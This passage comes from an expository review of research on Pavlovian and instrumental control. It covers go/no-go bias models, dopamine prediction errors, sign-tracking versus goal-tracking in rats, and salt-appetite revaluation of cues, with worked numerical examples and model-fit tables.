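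Practice may reduce Pavlovian bias less without the right kind of instruction. *Emotional cues reduce Pavlovian interference in feedback-based go and nogo learning* (Vahedi, Mundorf and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Ereira and colleagues, who trained five groups for three days on different versions of the task. The only version that reduced the bias used meaning-based responses instead of movements, showed many stimuli together and was presented as a game.

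The main finding from the 30 people scanned in 2012 was that activity in the striatum, and in the part of the midbrain that supplies it with dopamine, rose with the learned value of pressing and fell with the learned value of withholding. This held for both gains and losses, so these regions seemed to represent value together with whether the person was going to move. The researchers found no region that responded to the prospect of gain or loss in the way their model of the Pavlovian bias required. The task was poorly suited to finding one, because the value of a picture and the value of the best response to it rise and fall together.

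### A choice rule with a Pavlovian term

To explain the errors, Guitart-Masip and colleagues fitted six reinforcement learning models to the choices. The simplest learned a value for pressing and a value for withholding, separately for each picture. They then added random lapses, because people made occasional errors even on the easiest picture, and a constant bias towards pressing, because people pressed on more than half of the early trials whatever the picture. Neither addition explained why people found it so hard to withhold when they could win. The best model also included a Pavlovian term:

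preference for pressing = *Q*(press) + *b* + π*v*

preference for withholding = *Q*(withhold)

Here *b* is the constant bias and *v* is the state value of the picture. The model learns *v* from the same outcomes, and at the same rate, as the action values. π sets how strongly *v* affects pressing. *v* is positive when the picture predicts money, which favours pressing, and negative when it predicts a loss, which favours withholding. Apart from lapses, the probability of a press is the logistic function σ of the difference between the two preferences.

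Suppose, using invented numbers, a person has learned that withholding is better for a certain picture, with *Q*(withhold) = 0.8, *Q*(press) = 0.2 and *v* = 0.6. With no bias and no Pavlovian term, the person presses with probability σ(0.2 − 0.8) = σ(−0.6), or 35%. If *b* is 0.2 and π is 0.5, the preference for pressing becomes 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7, and the probability of pressing rises to σ(0.7 − 0.8) = σ(−0.1), or about 48%. The constant bias alone would have raised it to 40%, and the prospect of money adds the rest. The person's estimates have not changed and still favour withholding.

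The rule is nearly the same as the 2006 model's. Apart from the constant bias and the lapses, a model with Pavlovian weight ω makes the same choices as one with π = ω ÷ (1 − ω), if rewards are rescaled to match. A π of 0.5 corresponds to an ω of one third, and the weights of 0.64 to 0.85 that reproduce the behavior of Schwartz's pigeons at μ = 5 correspond to a π between about 1.8 and 5.7.

The model also shows why performance should be most impaired when people must withhold a response to win. The next table assumes that a correct response brings the better outcome 80% of the time, that *b* is 0.2, and that a gain or loss of £1 counts as 5 units, which has the same effect as a choice steepness of 5. The figures are the steady rates reached once behaviour and values have stopped changing.

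| Task | Effect of the Pavlovian term | Correct at π = 0 | Correct at π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press to win | Helps | 96% | 99% |
| Press to avoid a loss | Hinders | 96% | 93% |
| Withhold to win | Hinders | 94% | 76% |
| Withhold to avoid a loss | Helps | 94% | 97% |

The two conflicts are unequal because success changes *v* differently in each. As a person gets better at avoiding a loss, they lose money less often, so the picture becomes less threatening and the urge to hold back weakens. But getting better at withholding to win earns them more, which makes the picture more attractive and strengthens the urge to press. In the calculation, a person with π above about 1.1 presses on more than half of the withhold-to-win trials, which is worse than chance.

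Guitart-Masip and colleagues also considered whether people are just more sensitive to gains than to losses, or the reverse. A model with a separate sensitivity for each, but no Pavlovian term, did not fit as well as their winning model, which predicted the choices of 43 of the 47 participants better than chance.

### Learning faster from rewarded actions

Another possible explanation for the same errors is a bias in learning. People may learn a lot when a press brings a reward but little when doing nothing brings a punishment. Learning little in the second case is plausible because doing nothing does not feel like the cause of anything.

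Such a bias would produce the same four results without any cue having to trigger a response. On the withhold-to-win picture, an occasional press that happened to win would have a strong effect on learning and keep the person pressing. On the press-to-avoid picture, a person who does nothing keeps losing money but hardly connects the losses with doing nothing, and so is slow to start pressing. The task used in 2012 can't separate this bias from a Pavlovian response bias, because it has only one kind of press. If people press more when they could win, either the prospect of money has energised them or they have learned too strongly that pressing wins money.

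*Catecholaminergic challenge uncovers distinct Pavlovian and instrumental mechanisms of motivated (in)action* (Swart, Froböse and colleagues, 2017) added a second button. For each of eight cues, the correct response was to press left, press right or do nothing. A response bias should make people press both buttons, including the wrong one, more often when they could win. A learning bias should mainly strengthen the press that earned the reward.

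The 99 people in the analysis pressed more for cues that could lead to a gain than for cues that could lead to a loss, and this held for both correct and incorrect presses. The difference appeared on the first trial, before anyone could have learned from an outcome. The researchers had put green edges on cues that could win and red edges on cues that could lose. This made the first trial informative, but it is also a problem because people already associate green with going and red with stopping.

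In the model, a learning bias κ raises the learning rate after a rewarded press and lowers it after a punished failure to press. In the best-fitting version, the median learning rate was 0.021 in general, 0.034 after a rewarded press and 0.008 after a punished failure to press, so people updated about four times as much after the reward as after the punishment.

In *Frontal network dynamics reflect neurocomputational mechanisms for reducing maladaptive biases* (2018), Swart, Frank and colleagues repeated the experiment with 34 people while recording electrical activity from the scalp (EEG). This time participants had to learn from the outcomes which cues offered a gain and which threatened a loss. This removed the problem with the colours, but it also meant that a bias could no longer appear on the first trial. The table gives the fit of four models in each study, using a measure that penalises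 complexity. Lower values are better, and only differences within a column are meaningful.

| Model | 2017 study | 2018 study |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias only | 69,038 | 34,769 |
| With a response bias | 67,678 | 33,703 |
| With a learning bias | 67,602 | 34,261 |
| With both | 66,987 | 33,574 |

The model with both biases fits best in each study, but the evidence for a response bias is more consistent. Adding a response bias to a model that already has a learning bias improves the fit by more than 600 points in both studies. Adding a learning bias to a model that already has a response bias improves it by 691 points in the 2017 study but only 129 in the 2018 study.

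In the 2017 study, each person did the task twice, once after 20 mg of methylphenidate and once after a placebo. Methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) slows the removal of dopamine and noradrenaline after their release. Swart and colleagues expected that dopamine released by a reward would linger and strengthen the other button as well as the one the person had pressed. Across the whole group, the drug did not reliably change the bias. It increased the bias in people who could hold more in working memory and reduced it in people who could hold less. The effect was modest (a correlation of 0.21) and came mainly from presses of the wrong button, which fits a spread of credit between buttons or a stronger response bias better than it fits sharper learning about the correct button. The best model included both the spread of credit and the change in response bias.

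It is not well settled whether drugs strengthen or weaken the bias. The 2014 review describes an experiment in which levodopa, which raises dopamine, weakened it. A simple theory in which dopamine drives people towards reward would predict the opposite.

In the EEG study, theta-band activity (4 to 8 cycles per second) over the middle of the frontal cortex was higher on correct trials when the prospect and the correct response conflicted than when they agreed. The difference appeared 450 to 650 milliseconds after the cue, before the average response time of about 750 milliseconds. Stronger theta activity went with a weaker Pavlovian response bias, and this relationship explained the choices better than one between theta and the learning bias. This is some evidence that the two biases are separate processes.

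Vahedi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about learning in *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback*. They gave 56 people the one-press version of the task. Half saw the outcome 0.5 seconds after the computer confirmed their choice, and the other half saw it after 6.5 seconds. Earlier research had suggested that the striatum contributes less to learning when feedback is delayed, so a delay might weaken the bias if it arose there through learning. Both groups showed the bias.

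The best of the nine models Vahedi and colleagues compared had a response bias and no learning bias. It beat the next-best model, which had a learning bias instead, by an average of 2.55 points per person. Their strict criterion penalizes each extra parameter by about 5 points per person when everyone completes 160 trials, so adding a small learning bias to a response bias could easily improve the fit too little to offset the penalty. Some individuals were also best described by the learning bias.

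Their other analysis, of whether people repeated a choice, gave mixed results. People were more likely to repeat a rewarded press than a rewarded failure to press, as a learning bias predicts. But after a loss they were less likely to repeat doing nothing than to repeat a press, the opposite of the prediction. A constant preference for pressing could produce both results. The EEG showed no clear sign that people processed outcomes differently after pressing, but this is weak evidence because the tests could not rule out a meaningful difference. The evidence on timing is weak for the same reason. The data were too imprecise to show that the difference between the groups was within the range the researchers had decided in advance was too small to matter.

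Vahedi and colleagues cite another argument for a response bias. People who learn the task by watching someone else also show the bias, even though they have made no choices for a learning bias to act on. This argument is reasonable, but observers may still give more credit to another person's actions than to their inaction. Vahedi and colleagues also acknowledge a study by de Boer and colleagues in which a learning bias explained the whole effect.

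A response bias seems likely, since the effect on both buttons is hard to explain without one. Whether a learning bias adds much probably depends on the task. It can matter more in a version with several buttons and many cues, because people have more to learn.

### A bias that depends on control

The models so far treat the weight π as a fixed trait. In Dorfman and Gershman's theory, the weight instead depends on how much control the brain seems to have over the outcome. The brain learns to predict the outcome in two ways. One prediction uses only the cue, for example that a certain picture usually brings money. The other uses both the cue and the action, for example that this picture brings money if the person does nothing.

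The second predictor is more flexible, but it has to learn two numbers for each picture instead of one, with fewer trials for each number. With little experience, it can easily mistake chance for a pattern. If actions make no difference, the cue-only predictor should predict better. The choice rule is in effect the same as in the 2006 model, with ω as the probability that outcomes depend on the cue alone.

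After each trial, the odds move towards whichever predictor gave the actual outcome the higher probability. Suppose ω starts at 0.5, the cue-only predictor gives winning money a probability of 0.5, and the other predictor gives it a probability of 0.8 after withholding. If the person withholds and wins, the odds in favour of the cue-only predictor are multiplied by 0.5 ÷ 0.8, and ω falls to 0.38. If the person withholds and wins nothing, the odds are multiplied by 0.5 ÷ 0.2, and ω rises to 0.71. Over ten such trials with eight wins, ω falls from 0.5 to about 0.13. If the outcomes don't depend on what the person does, both predictors converge on the same predictions, but the cue-only predictor predicts slightly better until then because it learns from every trial.

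The theory therefore predicts more Pavlovian errors when people cannot control outcomes. Dorfman and Gershman tested this by mixing extra trials into the go/no-go task, on which rewards depended on the participant's actions for some participants but not for others. As predicted, the Pavlovian bias was stronger when control was low. This is better evidence than a good fit to existing choices, because the experimenters manipulated control and observed the effect on the bias.

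The weight should also change during a single session. Gershman and colleagues refitted data from the 30 people scanned for the 2012 study and from 34 people in an EEG study by Cavanagh and colleagues. They compared the earlier model, which has a fixed π, with a Bayesian model with a fixed weight and a Bayesian model whose weight changed from trial to trial. In both data sets, the model with the changing weight had a probability above 0.7 of being the most common in the population, which is moderate support. The comparison left out separate sensitivities to gains and losses, which had improved the earlier model, and did not include a learning bias.

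One result supports their account over a constant preference for pressing. Most participants' choices implied that they began by expecting good outcomes, so the model predicts that they should press too much at first, even on pictures that threaten a loss, and too little later. In the 2012 data, people did favour pressing on these pictures in the first 40 trials of the experiment and withholding in the last 40. A constant *b* does not change over time, but the earlier model can also produce some of this change because it has to learn that the picture is bad.

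The 2017 study by Swart and colleagues found a related problem with a fixed π. Their model slightly underestimated the difference between gain and loss cues in the first two trials and overestimated it later. A weight that falls as people discover they have control would change in the right direction. The effect of π already fades somewhat in their model, because a constant bias matters less as learning widens the gap between action values, but apparently not quickly enough.

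Gershman and colleagues also found that theta activity over the middle of the frontal cortex was lower when the estimated Pavlovian weight was higher. In the 2012 scans, a region at the side of the frontal lobe that is linked to stopping movements was more active when people withheld a press than when they pressed, but only when the weight was high. These results suggest that the brain tracks something like the weight, or at least that it works harder to stop a press when the weight is high. A later experiment by Csifcsák and colleagues intermittently took control away from some participants by giving them outcomes that other people had earned. The usual link between theta and the weight appeared only in people who kept control, but a direct comparison of the two groups did not give strong evidence of a difference.

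The theory has trouble explaining the people who never learned to withhold. The task gives them control throughout, so their Pavlovian weight should fall, as on an omission schedule, and their errors should fade. But a person who almost always presses gets little evidence about what withholding would bring. Guitart-Masip and colleagues raised a similar possibility, that someone who happens to win after an early press may keep pressing and never find out that withholding pays better. Making people withhold on some trials and showing them the result would test this. If the errors then disappeared, the cause would have been missing information and not a reflex that persists even when people have that information.

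### What a fitted number can show

Fitting π to a person's choices finds the value that makes those choices most probable under the model. If the model with π fits better than the same model without π, even after a penalty for the extra parameter, then people's choices depend on the prospect in a way that the simpler model misses. However, this comparison ranks only the models that the researchers chose to include.

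In the 2017 study, Swart and colleagues estimated a median π of 0.47 using a model with only a response bias. When they added a learning bias, the estimate for the same data fell to 0.12, so about three-quarters of the apparent Pavlovian response bias could equally be a bias in learning. In the 2018 study, the fall was smaller, from 0.6 to 0.4. The π estimated in 2012 may be inflated in the same way, and adding a parameter not yet considered could reduce it again.

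Individual estimates of π also need careful interpretation. The 2012 model did not allow π to go below zero, so positive estimates for every participant would not show that π was really positive in everyone. The 2017 model allowed negative values, and at least a quarter of participants had a negative estimate, meaning that the prospect of money made them slightly less inclined to press. Some of these estimates are probably noise.

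Researchers can check a model's fitting procedure by simulating people with known parameters and seeing whether it recovers them. Vahedi and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.92 between the true and recovered parameters. For the model with a changing weight, Gershman and colleagues reported an overall correlation of 0.62, and only 0.28 for one parameter, which they did not rely on. Good recovery shows that researchers can estimate π accurately from the data if the model is right, but it doesn't test that assumption, because the simulated data come from the model itself.

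Different processes could fit even the right equation. The term π*v* could describe a reflex or, as in the transfer experiments, a mistaken belief, here that money usually comes to people who do something. A mistaken belief does not as easily explain the slower presses of people who know the rules, since they don't need to guess.

The fits also do not establish that one learned value drives both controllers. The 2012 model assumes this by updating *v* and the action values from the same outcomes at the same rate. The 2017 model also reproduced the main features of the choices, but its Pavlovian term was a fixed amount for any cue that could lead to a win and the negative of that amount for any cue that could lead to a loss, regardless of how much the person had earned from the cue. An experiment could separate the two versions by offering different amounts of money, or by testing whether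 the urge to press grows as someone gets better at withholding to win. The urge should grow under the 2012 model but not if the Pavlovian term is fixed.

### Plans that stop at a large loss

In all these tasks the response is a movement. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, asked whether the prospect of a loss can also inhibit thinking. Planning several moves ahead is laborious because two choices at each step give 256 possible sequences of eight moves. A planner has to ignore most of them, which is called pruning the decision tree. The researchers proposed that people prune by reflex, and stop considering a sequence when they reach a large loss in it.

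Participants first learned a map of six positions, with two possible moves from each and a fixed gain or loss for every move. They then planned sequences of moves from different starting points to earn as much as possible. Some of the best sequences began with a large loss that later gains outweighed.

The model gives the planner a certain probability of continuing to look ahead after an ordinary move and a different one after a large loss. Take one route that loses 70 and then gains 140, for a total of 70, and another that loses 20 and then gains 20, for a total of zero. A planner who looks past any move with probability 0.8 values the first at −70 + 0.8 × 140 = 42 and the second at −20 + 0.8 × 20 = −4, and so takes the better route. If the probability after a large loss drops to 0.4, the first route is worth −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14, and the planner takes the worse one. (The probabilities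 are invented for the example.)

Huys, Eshel and colleagues found that people looked ahead less after large losses, even when this was strongly against their interests. Giving losses more weight than equal gains did not explain the result, because pruning still improved the model after they had allowed for this. Pruning also correlated with mild symptoms of low mood, although this does not show which causes which.

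If people stop planning at a large loss because of a Pavlovian effect, this complicates Dayan and colleagues' suggestion that a controller that plans ahead is less vulnerable to Pavlovian influence. Planning protects against that influence only if it goes far enough ahead, and here the prospect of a loss interferes with the planning. The response seems Pavlovian in that it is the same whether or not it helps. However, stopping at a large loss is also a reasonable way to save effort, and people could have learned it as a rule of thumb and applied it too widely. The experiment measures only people's moves, so the point at which they stopped thinking is inferred from a fitted parameter.

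## Brain studies on whether the two controllers share one value

The behavioural experiments do not show whether one learned value drives both controllers or each has its own. Researchers can sometimes distinguish these possibilities by recording from the brain or by changing an animal's needs.

The claim that the two controllers share one value can mean three things. Both may learn from the same reward, such as food or money. A single prediction error may update whatever each has learned. Or a single stored number, the state value *v*, may both help the animal choose actions and set how strongly a cue attracts it. In the 2006 model of Dayan and colleagues, the controllers share the reward and the stored number, but each action value has its own prediction error.

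Another design, the actor-critic, assumes all three. The critic learns *v*, while the actor stores a tendency to take each action and strengthens that tendency when the critic's prediction error is positive. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, see the critic as a natural candidate to support both kinds of learning because it evaluates situations rather than actions.

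### Dopamine as a prediction error

The prediction errors described so far compare the reward with the expected reward once per trial. The temporal-difference version makes the comparison at every moment:

prediction error = *r* + γ*v*(next) − *v*(now)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose a tone sounds at unpredictable times, food worth 1 follows it, and γ is 1. The errors are then:

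| Moment | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tone starts | 0 | 1 |
| Food arrives | 1 | 0 |
| Food fails to arrive after the tone | 0 | −1 |

The error moves from the food to the tone, because after training the tone is the first sign that food is coming. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues saw this shift in the firing of monkey brain cells that they presumed to release dopamine. Dopamine cells respond similarly to Pavlovian and instrumental cues, according to Dayan and Berridge, and animals readily learn actions that switch these cells on. Wanat, Garcia-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) report in *Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Encodes the Trace Period during Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioning* that when a cue lasts until the reward arrives, the dopamine response to the cue reflects the reward's relative value.

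This is good evidence that dopamine carries something like a prediction error, but weaker evidence that both controllers use the same one. Some dopamine cells fire in response to unexpected punishments, which they should not do if they signal a reward prediction error. Dayan and Berridge also cite evidence that prediction errors for situations and for actions appear in different parts of the striatum.

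In most experiments, the error in *v* is also nearly impossible to distinguish from the error in the action value. A trained animal usually takes the best action, so *v* is close to that action's value, and an unexpected reward produces about the same error in both. An omission schedule would separate the two errors. In the 2006 model, a bird with a Pavlovian weight of 0.8 has a *v* of 0.38 and knows that holding back always brings food. When it holds back and eats, the error in *v* is 0.62 and the error in the action value is zero. Recording dopamine in an animal that keeps losing food on such a schedule could show which error the signal follows.

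### Rats whose dopamine does not move to the cue

In 2011 Shelly Flagel and colleagues measured dopamine in sign-trackers and goal-trackers while a lever entered the cage and food followed, whatever the rat did. They recorded in the core of the nucleus accumbens using fast-scan cyclic voltammetry, which tracks dopamine release from moment to moment through a fine electrode.

Over six training sessions, the sign-trackers' dopamine response to the lever grew and their response to the food shrank, as expected under the prediction-error account. The goal-trackers showed no such shift. *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns* describes both of their responses as relatively stable throughout training, while *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* describes small responses to both events that followed a similar trend.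 But the goal-trackers had learned that the lever signaled food, because they went to the tray when it appeared.

Recordings from single cells in the accumbens partly match this result. *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns* reports that sign-trackers' cells fired less and less to the food, even within the first session, while goal-trackers' cells did not. Because the difference appeared so early, it probably did not result from several days of behaving differently.

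Drug experiments support the same conclusion. *A potential role for the paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus* describes work by Flagel's group showing that rats need dopamine in the accumbens core to learn and perform sign-tracking, but not goal-tracking. Inhibiting dopamine cells with light while the cue is present also disrupts the learning of sign-tracking but not of goal-tracking.

Two reviews from 2026 interpret these findings differently. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* treats the goal-trackers as evidence against a pure prediction-error account, because both types of rat learned the same prediction and so should have shown the same dopamine pattern. It favors incentive salience, the theory that dopamine makes a cue wanted rather than registering what the cue predicts. *Beyond dopamine* concludes that the dopamine signal is a prediction error, but that only sign-tracking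 depends on it. On either interpretation, an animal can learn that a lever means food without the dopamine signal moving to the lever, so that signal cannot be the only way to learn about a cue.

A third interpretation comes from the object-based model of Lesaint and colleagues. In *Modelling animal conditioning with factored representations in dual-learning*, Lesaint (2014) argues that dopamine looks odd in goal-trackers because the brain computes prediction errors for objects rather than whole situations. The food tray stays in the cage between trials, and its value falls when a rat checks it and finds nothing. Suppose food is worth 1, the tray loses a tenth of its value between trials, and each delivery of food corrects a fifth of the remaining error. The tray's value just before food then settles at about 0.64, so food still produces an error of about 0.36 however long training lasts.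 The lever is absent between trials, so it doesn't lose value this way.

This explanation still assumes a single kind of prediction error but no longer assumes that the situation has a single value. It also implies that removing the tray between trials should make the goal-trackers' response to food fade, which is easier to test than a claim about wanting.

*Dopamine receptor sensitivity and Pavlovian conditioned approach* (2025) adds to the evidence linking dopamine to approach to the cue. In that study, animals with more sensitive D2 receptors, one of the main types of dopamine receptor, did more sign-tracking, with no corresponding effect on goal-tracking. Animals with high sensitivity at both D1 and D2 receptors did more sign-tracking and less goal-tracking. These results seem to conflict with an earlier study that found higher D2 receptor gene expression in goal-trackers. The difference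 may arise because the earlier study did not separate receptors on the cells that release dopamine from receptors on the cells that receive it.

### A cue that becomes attractive without new learning

All this evidence concerns how animals learn a value. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) tested whether an animal's attraction to a cue depends only on the cue's learned value. Their experiment is the main example in Dayan and Berridge's paper.

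One lever entered the cage with its own sound before a squirt of salt solution into the rat's mouth. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and rats find it disgusting. Another lever with a different sound came before a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever predicted nothing. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. When the salt lever appeared, they turned away and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall, although this did not prevent the squirt.

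On a later day the researchers injected the rats, which had never been short of salt, with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt shortage. They then presented the levers again without any salt or sugar. On the first presentation, the rats approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled the salt lever almost as eagerly as the sugar lever. They engaged with the salt lever more than ten times as much as they had in training. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change.

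The rats must have known that the salt lever predicted saltiness in particular, and something in the brain must have revalued saltiness according to the body's current need. A stored value can't account for the result. The lever had only ever preceded something disgusting, so its stored value was negative, and the rats could not have updated it without tasting salt in their new state. A general increase in drive does not explain the result either, since the rats' response changed for only one of the three levers.

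The researchers also stained the brain for Fos, a protein that marks recently active cells. Activity rose in the nucleus accumbens, the ventral tegmental area (which supplies the accumbens with dopamine) and several other regions. In the ventral tegmental area, salt shortage had no detectable effect without the lever. Dayan and Berridge take this as a sign that dopamine can reflect a value calculated in the moment. Fos does not measure dopamine release, however, so their conclusion is an inference.

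An earlier experiment makes it less likely that the activity came from moving towards the lever. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes recordings from the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the accumbens. The cues were tones, so the rats had no object to approach. In training, only the sugar tone made these cells fire strongly. After the rats became short of salt, the salt tone made the cells fire at least as strongly as the sugar tone, again before the rats had tasted any salt in that state.

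### Adjusting the stored value or working it out again

Dayan and Berridge compare several ways in which a brain could do this. The simplest is Pavlov's idea of stimulus substitution, in which the cue activates some of the brain's response to the outcome. The lever would evoke saltiness, and the body's need for salt would act on that as it acts on real salt. This requires no planning, and it fits the finding that rats whose neocortex has been removed can still revalue what they learned about salt when they become short of it. But the cue never fully replaces the outcome. When the arrival of another rat predicts food, a hungry rat approaches and grooms the other rat but doesn't try to eat it.

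Zhang and colleagues proposed a formula that adjusts the stored value when the animal meets the cue again. A factor κ represents how the body's state has changed since training. It is 1 if nothing has changed, more than 1 if the need has grown and less than 1 if it has shrunk. There are two versions:

multiplicative: pull of the cue = κ*r* + γ*v*(next)

additive: pull of the cue = *r* + log κ + γ*v*(next)

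In the multiplicative version, hunger can increase the value of something good, but a positive κ can't turn a negative value positive. A negative κ could, but it would also reverse the order of preference. The table shows this with invented values for three salt solutions.

| Solution | Learned value | Multiplied by 3 | Multiplied by −1 | With 4 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salty | −1 | −3 | 1 | 3 |
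| Very salty | −2 | −6 | 2 | 2 |
| Extremely salty | −3 | −9 | 3 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues say that all three solutions usually become attractive and the least disgusting one remains the favourite. Only addition produces this result, so they use the additive version when a value changes sign and the multiplicative version otherwise.

Smith and Read (2018), in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, object to having two rules. In their model each outcome has several attributes, and each bodily need multiplies only the value of the attribute it concerns. A moderate salt solution might be worth 0.5 for supplying salt and 0 for the danger of too much salt, while a strong one might be worth 1 for supplying salt and −2 for the danger. If the need for salt is zero, the moderate solution is worth 0 and the strong one −2. If the need is 3, the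 moderate solution is worth 1.5 and the strong one 1, so the strong solution has become attractive but is still worth less than the moderate one.

The rule is neater, but with these numbers it keeps the right order only until the need passes 4. The strong solution becomes attractive when the need passes 2, and above 4 it is more attractive than the moderate one. The additive version never predicts this reversal, so testing rats at several levels of salt shortage might distinguish between the two models.

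Neither model works with only one stored number. Zhang and colleagues' model needs a different κ for salt, food and water, so the brain must know which outcome a cue predicts before it can apply the right κ. Their formula also separates the reward expected immediately from the reward expected later, which a single *v* adds together. Dayan and Berridge conclude that this kind of formula describes the size of the change but not how the brain produces it. They argue that the full calculation requires a model of the world, meaning knowledge of what follows each cue and what that is worth in the animal's present state, but they don't give a complete algorithm for it.

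Drugs can also change a cue's pull without changing what it predicts. Zhang and colleagues trained rats with two cues in sequence, followed by sugar. A prediction error should be largest at the first cue, which is the earliest sign of the sugar. In their multiplicative formula, κ acts only on the reward that is about to arrive, so a drug that raises κ should mostly boost the response to the second cue. Repeated large doses of amphetamine, followed by a month's wait, shifted firing in the ventral pallidum towards the second cue, and so did a single dose just before the test. The rats received sugar during these tests and could have learned more about it, so the salt experiments provide clearer evidence.

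Cues do not always change value so readily. In the transfer experiments, a cue could still make a rat work for a food that now disgusted it. Dayan and Berridge suggest that with long training the brain's representation of the food may blur from a particular flavour into "something tasty", which they call defocusing. Nausea linked to the flavour would then not affect the blurred representation. This is possible, but it makes their theory harder to refute, because a blurred prediction and a stored value would produce much the same behaviour. They propose telling the two apart with transfer tests that offer hungry and thirsty animals several categories of reward.

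### Can the controllers disagree about what salt is worth?

Instrumental behaviour seems to adapt to a new need more slowly. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine have argued that an animal must taste an outcome while in the new state before it changes how hard it works to get that outcome. Blocking dopamine receptors reduces the pull of a cue but doesn't prevent this learning. If they are right, a salt-deprived rat could be drawn to a lever that signals salt while its instrumental controller still assigns salt a negative value. The two controllers would assign different values to the same outcome, as well as favouring different actions.

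Dayan and Berridge offer another explanation, in which the two controllers share the same knowledge but use it differently. An animal in a new bodily state is unsure what an outcome is now worth, so its instrumental choices may fall back on habit until it tastes the outcome. A Pavlovian prediction may be less uncertain because it doesn't require judging whether an action works. There might then be "only one model-based knowledge system, but two control systems". They leave the question open. One experiment they suggest would interfere with signals from the prefrontal cortex to the dopamine cells and test whether a salt cue still becomes attractive at once.

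### Sign-tracking and model-free choice

If both controllers learn in the same way, rats that rely on stored values in a Pavlovian task should also rely on them when choosing actions. Moin Afshar, Cinotti and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Mediated, Model-Free Reinforcement-Learning Mechanisms in Pavlovian and Instrumental Tasks Are Related*, tested this with 20 male rats, later excluding one. The rats first had five sessions in which a lever entered the cage 25 times for ten seconds, followed each time by a sugar pellet. The researchers scored each rat from −1 for pure goal-tracking to 1 for pure sign-tracking.

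The rats then learned a two-stage choice. Pressing one lever usually lit one pair of ports, and pressing the other usually lit another pair. Poking a lit port sometimes brought sweetened milk, and the better port changed over time. In the final version, each lever lit its usual pair on 70% of trials and the other pair on 30%.

The unusual trials, which make up 30% of the total, distinguish two ways of learning. Suppose a rat presses the left lever, gets the ports that usually follow the right lever, and wins milk. A model-free learner presses left again because that press came before a reward. A model-based learner presses right because that lever usually leads to the ports that gave milk.

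The rats did some of both. Those that did more sign-tracking showed more of the model-free pattern, but there was no reliable link between sign-tracking and the model-based pattern (p = 0.16). The difference came from rewarded trials, after which the stronger sign-trackers were more likely to repeat their choice. Attraction to a particular lever does not seem to explain this, because the rats' model-free tendency was no stronger for the lever in the same position as the one that had signalled food.

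The study supports a shared way of learning but not a shared stored value, because rats that learn strongly from reward in one task could do so in the other while storing the results separately. Moin Afshar and colleagues accept that two separate mechanisms could produce the correlation. Each rat made about 1,500 choices in the final version, but the comparison between rats rests on 19 animals. Only three of the original 20 were clear goal-trackers, so the study was poorly suited to finding a link between goal-tracking and planning. Every rat also did the Pavlovian task first, and both tasks used levers.

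Sign-tracking goes with model-free choice, even though the salt lever attracted rats in a way that no model-free value allows. One possible explanation is that Moin Afshar and colleagues kept their rats equally hungry throughout, so stored values were never out of date. Sign-tracking could rely on stored values under such conditions and still change at once when the body's needs change.

### Changing the response without changing the value

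An animal's response to a cue can change even if the cue's value does not. In omission experiments by Townsend and colleagues, where moving a lever cancelled the food, rats switched from biting the lever to sniffing it. Drugs that block acetylcholine receptors in the accumbens core altered the speed of the switch. One type of these receptors, the nicotinic, sits mainly on the endings of dopamine cells, so acetylcholine could adjust the dopamine signal that makes cues attractive.

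In another experiment, 18 rats received the nicotinic blocker or an inactive fluid while the lever still signalled food and no omission rule applied. The drug had no reliable effect on pressing, so it did not simply change how attractive the lever was. In the later omission sessions, however, rats that had received the drug engaged less with the lever and checked the food tray more. Townsend and colleagues suggest that acetylcholine affects how flexibly a rat expresses its attraction to a cue.

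The effects were modest. Differences in how much food the rats earned fell just short of significance for both drugs (p = 0.065 and 0.073). In the nicotinic experiment, the two groups had begun to diverge during training, before any drug, although the researchers corrected for this. If the interpretation is right, the brain has some control over how a cue's value becomes movement. The 2006 model represents that step with only the weight ω and one fixed response. The drug challenge by Swart and colleagues changed people's Pavlovian bias in different directions, which is also easier to understand if a drug can affect this step as well as the value.

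### What the two controllers share

The evidence fits fairly well with both controllers learning from one source of reward. The same food teaches an animal to approach a cue and to repeat an action, and these experiments can be explained without a separate reward for approaching a lever. But the controllers may still diverge after training, since a new bodily need may change how strongly a cue attracts the animal before it changes what the animal will work for.

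The idea that both controllers learn from one signal holds only in a narrower form. Dopamine behaves like a prediction error when sign-trackers learn about a cue, and a similar signal probably helps animals learn which actions to repeat. The correlation between sign-tracking and model-free choice fits this. But goal-trackers learn what the lever predicts without the usual shift in dopamine. An error measured in units of reward is also not enough to teach an animal that a lever predicts salt, rather than just something bad.

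A single stored value cannot explain all the results. Rats that had avoided the salt lever began to approach it before its stored value could have changed. Specific transfer, which rats lose after damage to the basolateral amygdala, also depends on which reward a cue predicts.

A single *v* may still be a good approximation when the reward is always the same and the animal's needs stay constant. Schwartz's pigeons worked for one kind of grain at a steady body weight, and the people in the go/no-go tasks played for money. The 2006 model is therefore still usable for the experiments it was built to explain, but it would fail if the animal's needs changed during the experiment.

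## Whether the clash counts as a conflict of desires

Dayan and colleagues argue that a pigeon on an omission schedule, which loses its grain by pecking a lit key, need not want two things at once. On their shared-value interpretation, one controller works to turn the light on and the other approaches the light once it is on. The two clash on this schedule because approaching the light is a bad way to get grain.

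The 2006 simulations show only that two controllers with the same goals can clash. They are not evidence that real animals work this way, because Dayan and colleagues built the shared goals into the model.

The interpretation fits the cream bun less well than the pigeon. Dayan and colleagues describe a person who stops at a bakery on the way to work as drawn to a bun that does not suit their current motivation, by a value that does not follow their goals. In that case the controllers assign the bun different values and also prompt different actions.

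### A dieter passes a bakery

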